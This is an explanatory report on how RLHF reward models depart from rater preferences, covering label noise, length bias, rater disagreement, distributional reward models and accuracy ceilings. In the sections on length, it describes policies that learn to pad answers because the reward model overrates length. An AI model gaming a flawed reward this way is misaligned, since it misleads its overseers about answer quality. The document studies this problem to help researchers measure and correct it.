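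Random noise can also bias a reward model when it affects some judgments more than others. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters agreed more about refusals than about factual errors (0.94 versus 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). Suppose that, other things equal, raters prefer the accurate answer 80% of the time and the nicely formatted answer 70% of the time. A reward model that adds these two effects will score an accurate plain answer above an inaccurate formatted one by 0.54. If 30% of the labels then flip at random, but only in the comparisons about accuracy, where checking is hard, the learned value of accuracy drops from 1.39 to 0.49. The value of formatting stays at 0.85, so the inaccurate formatted answer now scores higher by 0.36.

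## How a reward model departs from the labels it was trained on

A reward model can misrepresent its raters' preferences even when the ratings contain no bias. There may be too few ratings. The network may rely on a feature that accompanies good responses without making them good. The responses it scores may be unlike any that people rated. The raters' choices may follow a pattern that no single score can express. Values inherited from the pretrained language model can also pull the scores away from the labels.

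### Too few ratings

Developers often have only one or two ratings of each pair, which is far too few to tell which response the rater population prefers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* derives the minimum number of ratings any method needs to identify the preferred response with at most a 5% chance of error. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, the minimum is 20 ratings of that pair, and if they split 52 to 48, it is about 500. Counting votes requires about 65 ratings in the first case and 1,700 in the second.

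Reward models can learn from few labels because they pool pairs that share features, but a large network can also fit each label individually. The loss on a single label keeps falling as the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, so minimizing it can push the gap past the level that matches the population's preferences. If 60% of raters prefer a response and the network, trained on one label favoring it, gives it a 90% probability of being chosen, the fit error on that pair is 1.79 in log-odds.

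When ratings are scarce, a reward model is most likely to misrank responses that are close in reward. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two rewards that put 16 items in the same order. One had uneven gaps between items, and the other spaced them evenly so that no two were very close. With few comparisons, networks recovered the order much better from the evenly spaced reward, especially for the pairs that were closest under the uneven one. This advantage shrank as the number of comparisons increased.

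### A feature that accompanies preferred responses

Suppose raters choose the more informative of two answers 75% of the time and don't care about length. If the more informative answer is also the longer one in 80% of their pairs, the longer answer wins 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). Length is much easier for a network to compute from the text than informativeness, so a small network, or one trained on little data, may score responses by length instead. It will then predict a 65% preference for the longer answer in every pair.

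This shortcut works fairly well on ordinary pairs but fails when an answer is padded, or made longer without adding content. Raters would split 50 to 50 between the padded and unpadded versions, but the reward model predicts that 65% would prefer the padded one, a fit error of 0.62. A policy trained on this reward would learn to pad even though the raters have no bias toward length.

A network that could measure informativeness exactly would give length no weight, because length would not improve its predictions of these raters' choices. More ratings and a larger network therefore help, as long as some of the rated pairs compare a short, informative answer with a long, uninformative one. If the longer answer were more informative in every pair, no number of such ratings could show whether the raters preferred length or informativeness.

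### Responses unlike any that people rated

Pukdee and colleagues define a quantity called connectivity, which measures how well the rated pairs pin down the reward on the responses that the model will later score:

$$\lambda \;=\; \inf_{f,\,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{rated pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{later responses}}\,[\,f-g\,]}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions that the network could represent, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores $f$ gives the two responses in a pair. The numerator measures how much $f$ and $g$ disagree about the rated pairs, and the denominator measures their disagreement about later responses to the same prompt. The inf is the lowest ratio over all choices of $f$ and $g$.

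When the connectivity $\lambda$ is close to zero, two rewards can nearly agree on the rated pairs but score new responses very differently, and training may produce either one. For example, if the longer answer in every rated pair is also the more informative one, a reward for length and a reward for informativeness agree on every pair, so $\lambda$ is zero. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error in reward gaps that is proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the guarantee is weak when $\lambda$ is small.

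They also measured connectivity on real data. They trained the last layer of four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback was 82% accurate, and the one trained on SHP, which comes from Reddit votes, was 78% accurate. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, were 74% and 75% accurate. Those two datasets had the lowest connectivity to the test pairs.

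Unfamiliar responses probably explain part of that drop. However, the test labels came from another reward model, whose scores may not match the preferences of the people who labeled HH-RLHF. If they don't, even a reward model that reproduced those people's preferences perfectly would lose accuracy on the test.

In RLHF the problem grows during training, because the policy moves away from the responses that people rated.

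### Choices that no single score can express

Raters may pick the more accurate of two answers when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and the more readable one when it isn't. Suppose answer A is the most readable and least accurate, C is the reverse, and B is in between. Raters choose A over B and B over C because those differences in accuracy are too small to notice. But they choose C over A because that difference is obvious. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons.

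Bradley-Terry scores always produce a ranking, so they can't fit a cycle of preferences. If each of the three choices in the example has a 60% majority, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, which is off by 0.405 in log-odds, and collecting more ratings doesn't reduce this error.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an exact test of whether any set of scores can reproduce the choice rates. Such a set exists if and only if the log-odds of the choices sum to zero around every loop, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the example the sum is 1.22, so no set of scores can reproduce the rates.

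The paper applies the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. In simulated votes from a population that obeyed Bradley-Terry, chance alone produced an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and a share as high as 4.2% would be rare (p = 0.008).

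The votes violate Bradley-Terry, but not by much. After a correction for chance, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. The votes compare whole language models and are pooled over many prompts and people. Pooling can create a cycle even when each voter is consistent. If one voter ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The result therefore doesn't measure how often raters' choices between responses to one prompt are cyclic.

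A developer who finds strong cycles can use a model that scores pairs instead of single responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one in which swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of the score, so it can represent cycles.

### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) examined which choices a reward model can predict in advance and which it gets right only after training on them. They used two datasets:

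- In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries rated responses from 1 to 100. The opening responses in each conversation came from a pool of 21 language models. The dataset yields 57,900 pairs.
- In the English part of Community Alignment, about 770 people in India and the United States picked the best of four responses, all written by the same model. This yields 137,000 pairs.

The researchers drew 25 training subsets from each dataset and trained a reward model on each, starting from a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Every pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was absent from the other five. They kept each user's choices together, so that no model could learn a user's tastes from some choices and face a test on the rest. For each pair they then computed its counterfactual memorisation:

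$$\mathrm{CM} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair in training}\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair held out}\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice. If the average is 0.9 among the 20 models that trained on the pair and 0.4 among the other five, the pair scores 0.5.

A large difference between the average predictions of reward models trained with and without a pair is direct evidence of fit error. The population's choice rate on a pair doesn't depend on whether the pair is in the training set, so if the two averages differ by more than chance, at least one is wrong. Large differences were rare, and the reward models got most pairs right whether or not they had trained on them.

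To find out how the memorised pairs differ from the rest, Verhoeven and colleagues used software to annotate each response for 84 features, covering its length and complexity, emotion, politeness, type of speech act, compliance or refusal, and sycophancy. They added facts from the datasets, such as which model wrote the response. They then trained a small neural network to use the differences between the chosen and rejected responses to predict the trained-on probability, the held-out probability and the gap between the two. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. A method called SHAP estimated how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

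**Easy pairs.** The reward models mainly memorised pairs where the user had a strong preference. In PRISM, when a user rated one response far above the other, the models tended to give the preferred response a high probability if the pair was in their training data. On held-out pairs, the size of the rating gap made almost no difference unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would instead predict obvious cases from general rules and memorise the close ones.

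For PRISM, this partly follows from the training method, because the loss already included the gap between the user's ratings. The loss did not include such a gap for Community Alignment, where the researchers estimated the strength of a preference from how different users answered the same prompt. That estimate was the best predictor of memorisation in that dataset. The sign of fit error is that the probabilities changed so much when the pair was missing from training. High probabilities for pairs the model was trained on are not a fault in themselves, because even a perfect reward model would give more probability to a lopsided choice than to an even split.

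In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward models scored some language models higher than others and had to memorise the pairs in which users preferred a response from a model that usually scored low. This looks like a shortcut, but it may reflect users' real preferences for models that write better answers. The reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' own (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85).

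Community Alignment has only one writer, and the corresponding cue in that dataset was the user. The reward models' held-out predictions were much worse for users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference between these users and the others in their English or their topics. These users may have different preferences, or the reward models may have learned something about how the dataset was put together.

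The reward models' predictions depended more on cues such as length and compliance for held-out pairs than for training pairs. The models predicted the user's choice well when the user chose the longer or more compliant response, but had to memorise many of the exceptions. In PRISM, the chosen response was often very brief, sometimes a single word, in the pairs the models got right only after training.

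A reward model with no fit error could show the same pattern. If most people prefer the longer response, the best prediction for a new pair will often be that the user prefers the longer one, and it will be wrong whenever a user chooses the shorter one. PRISM usually has only one user's rating of a pair, so it can't show whether that user was typical. To prove that the reward model overgeneralises the cue, researchers would have to show that it gives the cue more weight than the population does.

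The training schedule also exaggerated memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes over the data, but held-out accuracy was best after one pass, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation. A partial rerun with a model three times as large gave similar results.

### Length in ratings, rewards and policies

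Length is the most studied of these cues. *A Long Way To Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) traces it from the labels through the reward model to the policy, using seven-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets. Only WebGPT, a set of answers to open-ended questions, has labels from human raters. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers. RLCD has synthetic labels, made by instructing a language model to write one helpful response and one unhelpful one.

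| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length with reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training on the reward (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations are calculated across eight responses to the same prompt. For the last row, the researchers sorted responses into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT the reward hardly rose within groups, so nearly all of the policy's improvement in reward came from writing longer answers.

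They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged the answers in place of people, and they may favour longer ones. That bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-only policy.

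The labels thus favored longer answers only slightly (55.7%), while the reward correlated strongly with length (0.72). This contrast does not by itself show fit error, because the correlation measures how consistently reward rises with length, not how steeply. A reward that depended only on length and rose gently with it could match WebGPT's 55.7%, with the longer response scoring about 0.23 higher on average, and its correlation with length would still be 1.

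Longer responses also tend to contain more information. Singhal and colleagues noted that raters "may legitimately prefer longer and more informative outputs", and that the success of the length-only reward does not show that the preference judgments are flawed. The same correlation could therefore arise because raters value the extra information, because they are swayed by length itself, or because the reward model uses length as a shortcut for something else they value.

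Singhal and colleagues found better evidence of fit error when they changed the training data. They added pairs in which a response written for the prompt was preferred to one written for a different prompt. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy on held-out labels rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. On the other two datasets, the correlation fell by less and accuracy did not drop. This suggests that the reward model did not need much of its dependence on length to predict the labels. The evidence is still indirect, because accuracy ignores the size of the reward gaps.

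They also tried discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward vanished, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance, so the reward model had relied on length for much of its ability to predict those raters' preferences. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so an imbalance in the labels can't be the only source of a reward model's preference for length.

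### What later work on length changed

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard reward model on part of HH-RLHF. The model was 80% accurate where raters had chosen the longer response but 59% accurate where they had chosen the shorter. Chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones across the whole dataset, averaging 956 characters against 940 (Oprea and Bâra, 2026, *Preference learning in shades of gray*). The model's reward rose steeply with length among short responses, more slowly among medium ones and erratically among long ones. A single correlation between reward and length would hide both the accuracy gap and this uneven pattern.

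These figures imply that the reward model scored the longer response higher in about 64% of pairs with unequal lengths, while raters chose it in about 59%. This gap still doesn't prove fit error. If raters had a 59% chance of choosing the longer response in every pair, a reward model that matched this probability perfectly would always score the longer response higher. Its accuracy would then be 100% on pairs where the longer response had won and 0% where it had lost.

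When Zhao and colleagues trained the reward model to depend less on length, the two accuracies moved to 71% and 67%, but overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. Removing pure fit error should not make a reward model worse at predicting its raters' choices, so either some of the model's dependence on length reflected the raters' own, or the correction also removed something useful.

The same caution applies to tests made up only of exceptions. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses LMArena votes in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that overrates length will do badly on these pairs, but a perfect model of the voters might too if most of them would have picked the longer response. Pairs that differ only in length avoid this problem if several people rate each pair.

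Developers have tried to train away the preference for length, although *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for one feature can shift optimization pressure to others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared scores for a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model could not distinguish the concise correct answer from the wrong one, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

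Researchers can therefore no longer assume that a reward model prefers longer answers. The experiment used correctness as its standard and involved no raters, so it doesn't show what caused the reversal. The newer models may have learned to penalise length more than their labels did, or they may have faithfully learned from labels that already penalised it.

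## What disagreement among raters does and does not show

Several ratings of the same pair show how often raters disagree, but PRISM usually lacks them. Developers cannot safely assume that disagreement is noise around a right answer or that agreement is a sign of good labels, though they have tended to assume both. A reward model that ignores disagreement can misrepresent its raters even when it always predicts the majority's choice.

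### Four causes of a split vote

If three of five raters choose answer A and two choose answer B, the recorded 3-to-2 vote doesn't show why they disagreed. The two who chose B may have clicked carelessly at the end of a long shift, or they may have noticed a false date in A that the other three missed. The prompt may have been unclear, so that A answers one reading of it and B another. Or all five may have read carefully and understood the task, and two of them prefer a plainer style.

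| Cause | The same rater, asked again | What would end the split | What it does to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often switches | More care | Adds label noise |
| An error that some raters miss | Usually repeats the choice | Pointing out the error | Adds rater bias, if the standard is accuracy |
| An unclear task | Repeats the choice while reading the task the same way | A clearer prompt or instruction | Adds rater bias, if the developer meant one reading |
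| Different tastes or values | Repeats the choice | Nothing | Adds no error, unless the standard takes a side |

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives a similar list, based on 132 publications and ten interviews. It adds two cases: material that doesn't contain enough information for anyone to judge, and unsuitable raters, such as an AI system standing in for the people whose preferences the developer wants. Retraining raters can fix carelessness but not an unclear instruction. Managers often misidentify the cause, and some respond to widespread disagreement by rejecting the work of large numbers of raters and refusing to pay them.

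Asking the same person the same question twice is the obvious way to detect careless rating, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such a test, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same response 68.0% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and fell to 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

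A rater who has a settled preference on every pair, but departs from it at random 20% of the time, would repeat a choice 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), and two such raters with identical preferences would agree with each other equally often. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so inconsistency within each person could in principle produce that much disagreement without any difference in taste. Ten people are too small a sample to show how common such inconsistency is.

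Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the rating that rater $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as a sum:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is the error caused by the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the rater's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary lapse. We can detect lapses from one person's repeated ratings, and differences in tendency by comparing people across many items. But every rating of an item includes both $\mu_j$ and $\beta_j$, so the ratings alone aren't enough to separate the true label from an error that everyone makes.

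For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues use a version in which each rater has their own true label, and they give a test for choosing the version that better suits a dataset. They tried it on judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, so we don't yet know how well it works on preferences.

### How often raters split, and over what

Individual votes are hard to find. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that the major public preference datasets have either a single rater for each example or one merged label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets whose creators had previously released only the merged labels:

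- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four raters. They chose a response or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant.
- HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five raters. They scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

The researchers called a pair of responses diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of the preferences was significant. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, so it contained less disagreement than the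 full set of annotations.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out what raters disagreed about, and devised ten categories of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to test how consistently they could apply the categories. A pair can belong to several categories, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

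| What the responses differed in | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of an underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity, or how much knowledge they assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
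| One complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, such as invented facts | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. In a HelpSteer2 example, a user asks a technical question about number theory, and the two responses name different, unsuitable algorithms. Zhang and colleagues conclude that personal preferences cause most disagreements, and that factors such as length, complexity and how raters interpret the prompt influence more than 75% of them.

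That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the responses and did not question or retest the raters, so the table is better evidence of what raters could have disagreed about than of why they did. Carelessness can't be seen in a response, so the researchers had no category for it. The necklace pair would count as a disagreement about length even if one of the raters had pressed the wrong button. The researchers also agreed moderately with each other about the causes (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

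Disagreement among raters changes how to interpret the preference for length, which earlier studies measured across all raters together. If raters choose the longer answer 55% or 60% of the time, that rate may be an average of people who want detail and people who want brevity, with no individual rater slightly preferring length.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found little evidence that raters disagree more when the two responses are about equally good. Jha used MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair, and sorted the pairs by how far apart the two language models were in overall quality. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 48.1% of pairs in the most closely matched third and 51.4% in the least closely matched. These figures depend on a rule for breaking ties, and a weaker model can still write the better response to a particular prompt.

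### Why a decisive reward on a divided pair is fit error

Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, both starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained one on the majority's choice for each pair and the other on every rating. The table gives the average probability that these models assigned to whichever response they scored higher, on 500 held-out MultiPref pairs.

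| Raters' votes on the test pair | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every rating |
|---|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The models were about as confident on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs that didn't. On HelpSteer2 they were slightly less confident on diverging pairs, at 0.722 against 0.751 with majority choices. Language models acting as judges behaved similarly. One declared a winner on 73.8% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

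A reward model can pick the response most raters prefer and still have fit error, because it also has to match how often they prefer it. If raters prefer a response 60% of the time and the reward model predicts 80%, the fit error is 0.98 in log-odds. With $\beta = 3$ and even starting odds, the policy would write the minority's preferred response only 2% of the time, instead of 23%.

Merging votes into a majority label before training builds this error into the target. If 60% of the population prefers a response, a majority of five raters will prefer it 68% of the time. If 80% prefer it, the majority will prefer it 94% of the time. A reward model trained on unlimited majority labels would learn these inflated rates.

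A panel's vote is a rough measurement of the population's preference. When 80% of the population prefers one response, a panel of four fails to be unanimous 59% of the time. A reward model that predicts 80% on such a pair is right, even if the panel split 2 to 2. The better evidence of fit error is that confidence barely changed between pairs where raters agreed and pairs where they diverged. If choice rates vary from pair to pair, the diverging pairs must on average be closer to even, so a model that tracked the rates would be less confident about them.

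Training on every rating corrects part of the problem. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices had an average confidence of 76% but matched only 66% of individual ratings. The model trained on every rating had an average confidence of 65% and matched 65% of them. It was no longer overconfident on average, but it still didn't predict which pairs people would disagree on.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, similarly compared a model trained on majority choices with one trained on soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each response. On the preference benchmark PPE-P, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.295 for the MultiPref model trained on majority choices and 0.236 for the one trained on soft labels. On RewardBench, the majority-trained model did slightly better (0.194 against 0.209),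 so the advantage of soft labels depends on the test. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the choice between the two kinds of label as a choice of voting rule, since it determines how much a minority counts.

### Reward models that predict a spread

A Bradley-Terry model can represent an even split only by giving both responses the same reward. It therefore treats a pair that everyone finds equal just like a pair with two passionate camps. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the chance that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is

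$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread means that different raters would value the response very differently.

Zhang and colleagues extended this method to use ties and the strength of each preference. In their version, a difference in reward of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training matches the predicted share of each outcome to its share of the raters' votes.

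They used AUROC to measure how well each model could pick out diverging pairs. AUROC is the chance that a random diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the standard model trained on majority choices scored 0.458 and the new model scored 0.615, though they predicted choices with almost the same accuracy (66.3% and 66.4%). On HelpSteer2, the best distributional model predicted the share of raters who would give each score from 1 to 5. Its AUROC was 0.648, compared with 0.489 for the best standard model.

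The gains strengthen the case that the standard models have fit error. The distributional models were given only the text of new pairs, so whether a pair will divide raters is partly predictable from the text, and the standard models did not capture this. But an AUROC of 0.615 is still weak, because it means the model ranks an agreed pair as more divisive than a diverging one nearly four times in ten. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) also found disagreement hard to predict in another task, detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Models trained on soft labels beat a simple word-frequency baseline at spotting contested comments by only 0.01 to 0.08 in AUROC.

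The spread is also hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise choices can't determine its size, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choice rates unchanged. They fix the scale by adding two labels for each response, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. Trained on MultiPref with threshold labels from one AI judge, their model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a standard model trained on MultiPref with soft labels. On PPE-P, however, it scored slightly lower, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%. The threshold labels also reflect the judge's own opinions, so the gain on RewardBench does not necessarily mean that the model predicts MultiPref's raters better.

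Disagreement among raters is different from the uncertainty in a reward model that comes from limited data. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to measure that uncertainty, such as training several reward models and seeing how much their scores vary. Collecting more ratings should reduce this variation, but it won't make people who want different things agree.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement limits how often any reward model can predict individual choices. If a share $p$ of the population prefers one response in a pair, the best possible guess matches a random rater with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. The accuracy ceiling $c$ is the average of this probability over all pairs.

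Developers more often know $a$, the rate at which two raters agree, which is the average of $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The two are related by

$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right).$$

InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy in predicting a rater's choices was between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is 72.6% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83.6% if every pair divides them to the same degree. InstructGPT's reward models predicted new raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy. If the pairs used to measure agreement and accuracy were comparable, the models were 3 to 14 percentage points less accurate than the best possible model.

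With several votes on each pair, researchers can estimate a ceiling more directly. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked panels of five professional designers to compare images made by AI. If $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the votes for the two images and $R$ is the number of raters, their "leave-one-out" ceiling for the pair is

$$\mathrm{LOO} = \frac{\max(v_a, v_b)}{R}.$$

The majority's share of the vote is 0.6 in a 3 to 2 split, 0.8 in a 4 to 1 split and 1.0 in a 5 to 0 split. These splits made up 46.6%, 36.1% and 17.3% of the pairs, so the average share was 0.741. A small network trained on the designers' choices was 61.1% accurate, which appears to leave a large gap between its accuracy and that average.

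Most of that gap comes from the formula. It counts how often a designer agrees with the majority but, despite its name, includes the designer's own vote in that majority. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69. A strict count compares each designer with the other four. On a pair that splits the panel 3 to 2, each designer in the majority is compared with a 2 to 2 tie, which earns half a point, and each designer in the minority is compared with a 3 to 1 majority for the other image, which earns nothing. The average is 0.3 instead of 0.6. The values for the other splits don't change, and the overall ceiling drops to 0.602. The trained network was therefore about as good at predicting the panel as another designer would be.

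Zhu and colleagues also calculate that a model would score 0.767 if it were always right on 4 to 1 and 5 to 0 pairs and guessed on the rest. They advise treating any accuracy above 0.78 on this dataset as a sign of leaked test data or faulty labels. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each kind of split to show whether a model fails on close votes or clear ones.

Rater disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be. If a model's accuracy is well below a properly estimated ceiling, the model has fit error. A model that reaches the ceiling ranks pairs as well as any model could, but it may still be overconfident. The ceiling depends only on how much the raters agree, so it would be higher if they all made the same mistake.

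### Pooling raters who want different things

Raters' choices can depend on facts that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues call these facts hidden context. If $u(a,z)$ is the value of response $a$ to a rater in context $z$, the choice rate is the share of contexts in which $a$ is worth more than $b$, with ties counting half:

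$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac12 \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big].$$

How much more $a$ is worth has no effect. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 20% of users have low incomes and value the information at 10, and each of the others loses 1 in wasted time, including it is worth 1.2 per user on average ($0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1$). But raters drawn from these users choose the response that includes it only 20% of the time, so that response's reward is 1.39 lower and the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

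With more than two responses, pooling can also give the highest reward to a response that no rater ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that rewards follow average win rates, as in a Borda count, even when raters' contexts differ. For example, a risky request might get four responses: full instructions, a refusal, a vague half-answer, and a badly written half-answer. Half the raters judge helpfulness and rank them, from best to worst, full instructions, vague half-answer, badly written half-answer, refusal. The other half judge safety and rank them refusal, vague half-answer, badly written half-answer, full instructions. The vague half-answer has the highest average win rate, so it gets the highest reward.

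The half-answer always beats its badly written version and wins half the time against each of the others, for an average of 67%. The full instructions and the refusal each average 50%. The half-answer therefore gets the highest reward, although no rater ranks it first. Its fitted reward is 0.53 above that of the full instructions, which implies that it would win 63% of comparisons between the two, but raters split evenly. A policy that starts out equally likely to write each of the four responses would write the half-answer 69% of the time at $\beta = 3$. If developers drop the badly written version from the comparisons, the other three responses tie.

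A developer may want a compromise among raters, and pooling their comparisons is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned reward ranks responses by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. They also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone.

Hidden context can produce either fit error or rater bias. In the Pell Grant example, a reward difference of −1.39 matches the raters' choices exactly, so fit error is zero. If the standard is the average benefit to users, the whole error is the gap between the raters' choices and that standard, which is rater bias by definition, even though every rater reported their own interest correctly. Neither a better network nor more careful raters would remove it. The developer would have to change who is asked or how their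 answers are combined. In the four-response example, the 0.53 is fit error, because a single score per response can't reproduce the pooled choice rates.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has this kind of mixture, since raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both parts and 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness. However, the harmlessness model's accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance.

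Their distributional model detected the mixture without being given information on which raters had judged what. Differences between responses, rather than the spread within each one, accounted for a share of 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the combination. This share stays the same if every mean and spread is doubled, so it avoids the scale problem that Fang and colleagues describe. It still can't identify the cause of a low share, because careless raters would also widen the spread.

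Zhu and colleagues looked for factions among their designers by counting cycles in the majority's preferences. Random rankings would produce a cycle in 21% of prompts. The actual rates ranged from 6% to 15%, and they concluded that the designers shared a weak common taste and did not form factions. But factions can exist without cycles. If three designers rank the images in one order and two rank them in the opposite order, the majority's preferences always match those of the three, and no cycle appears.

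### Agreement on a wrong answer

If each rater independently catches an error with probability $p$, two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is 82% whether nine raters in ten catch the error or nine in ten miss it. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, and their agreement rate alone would not have revealed this.

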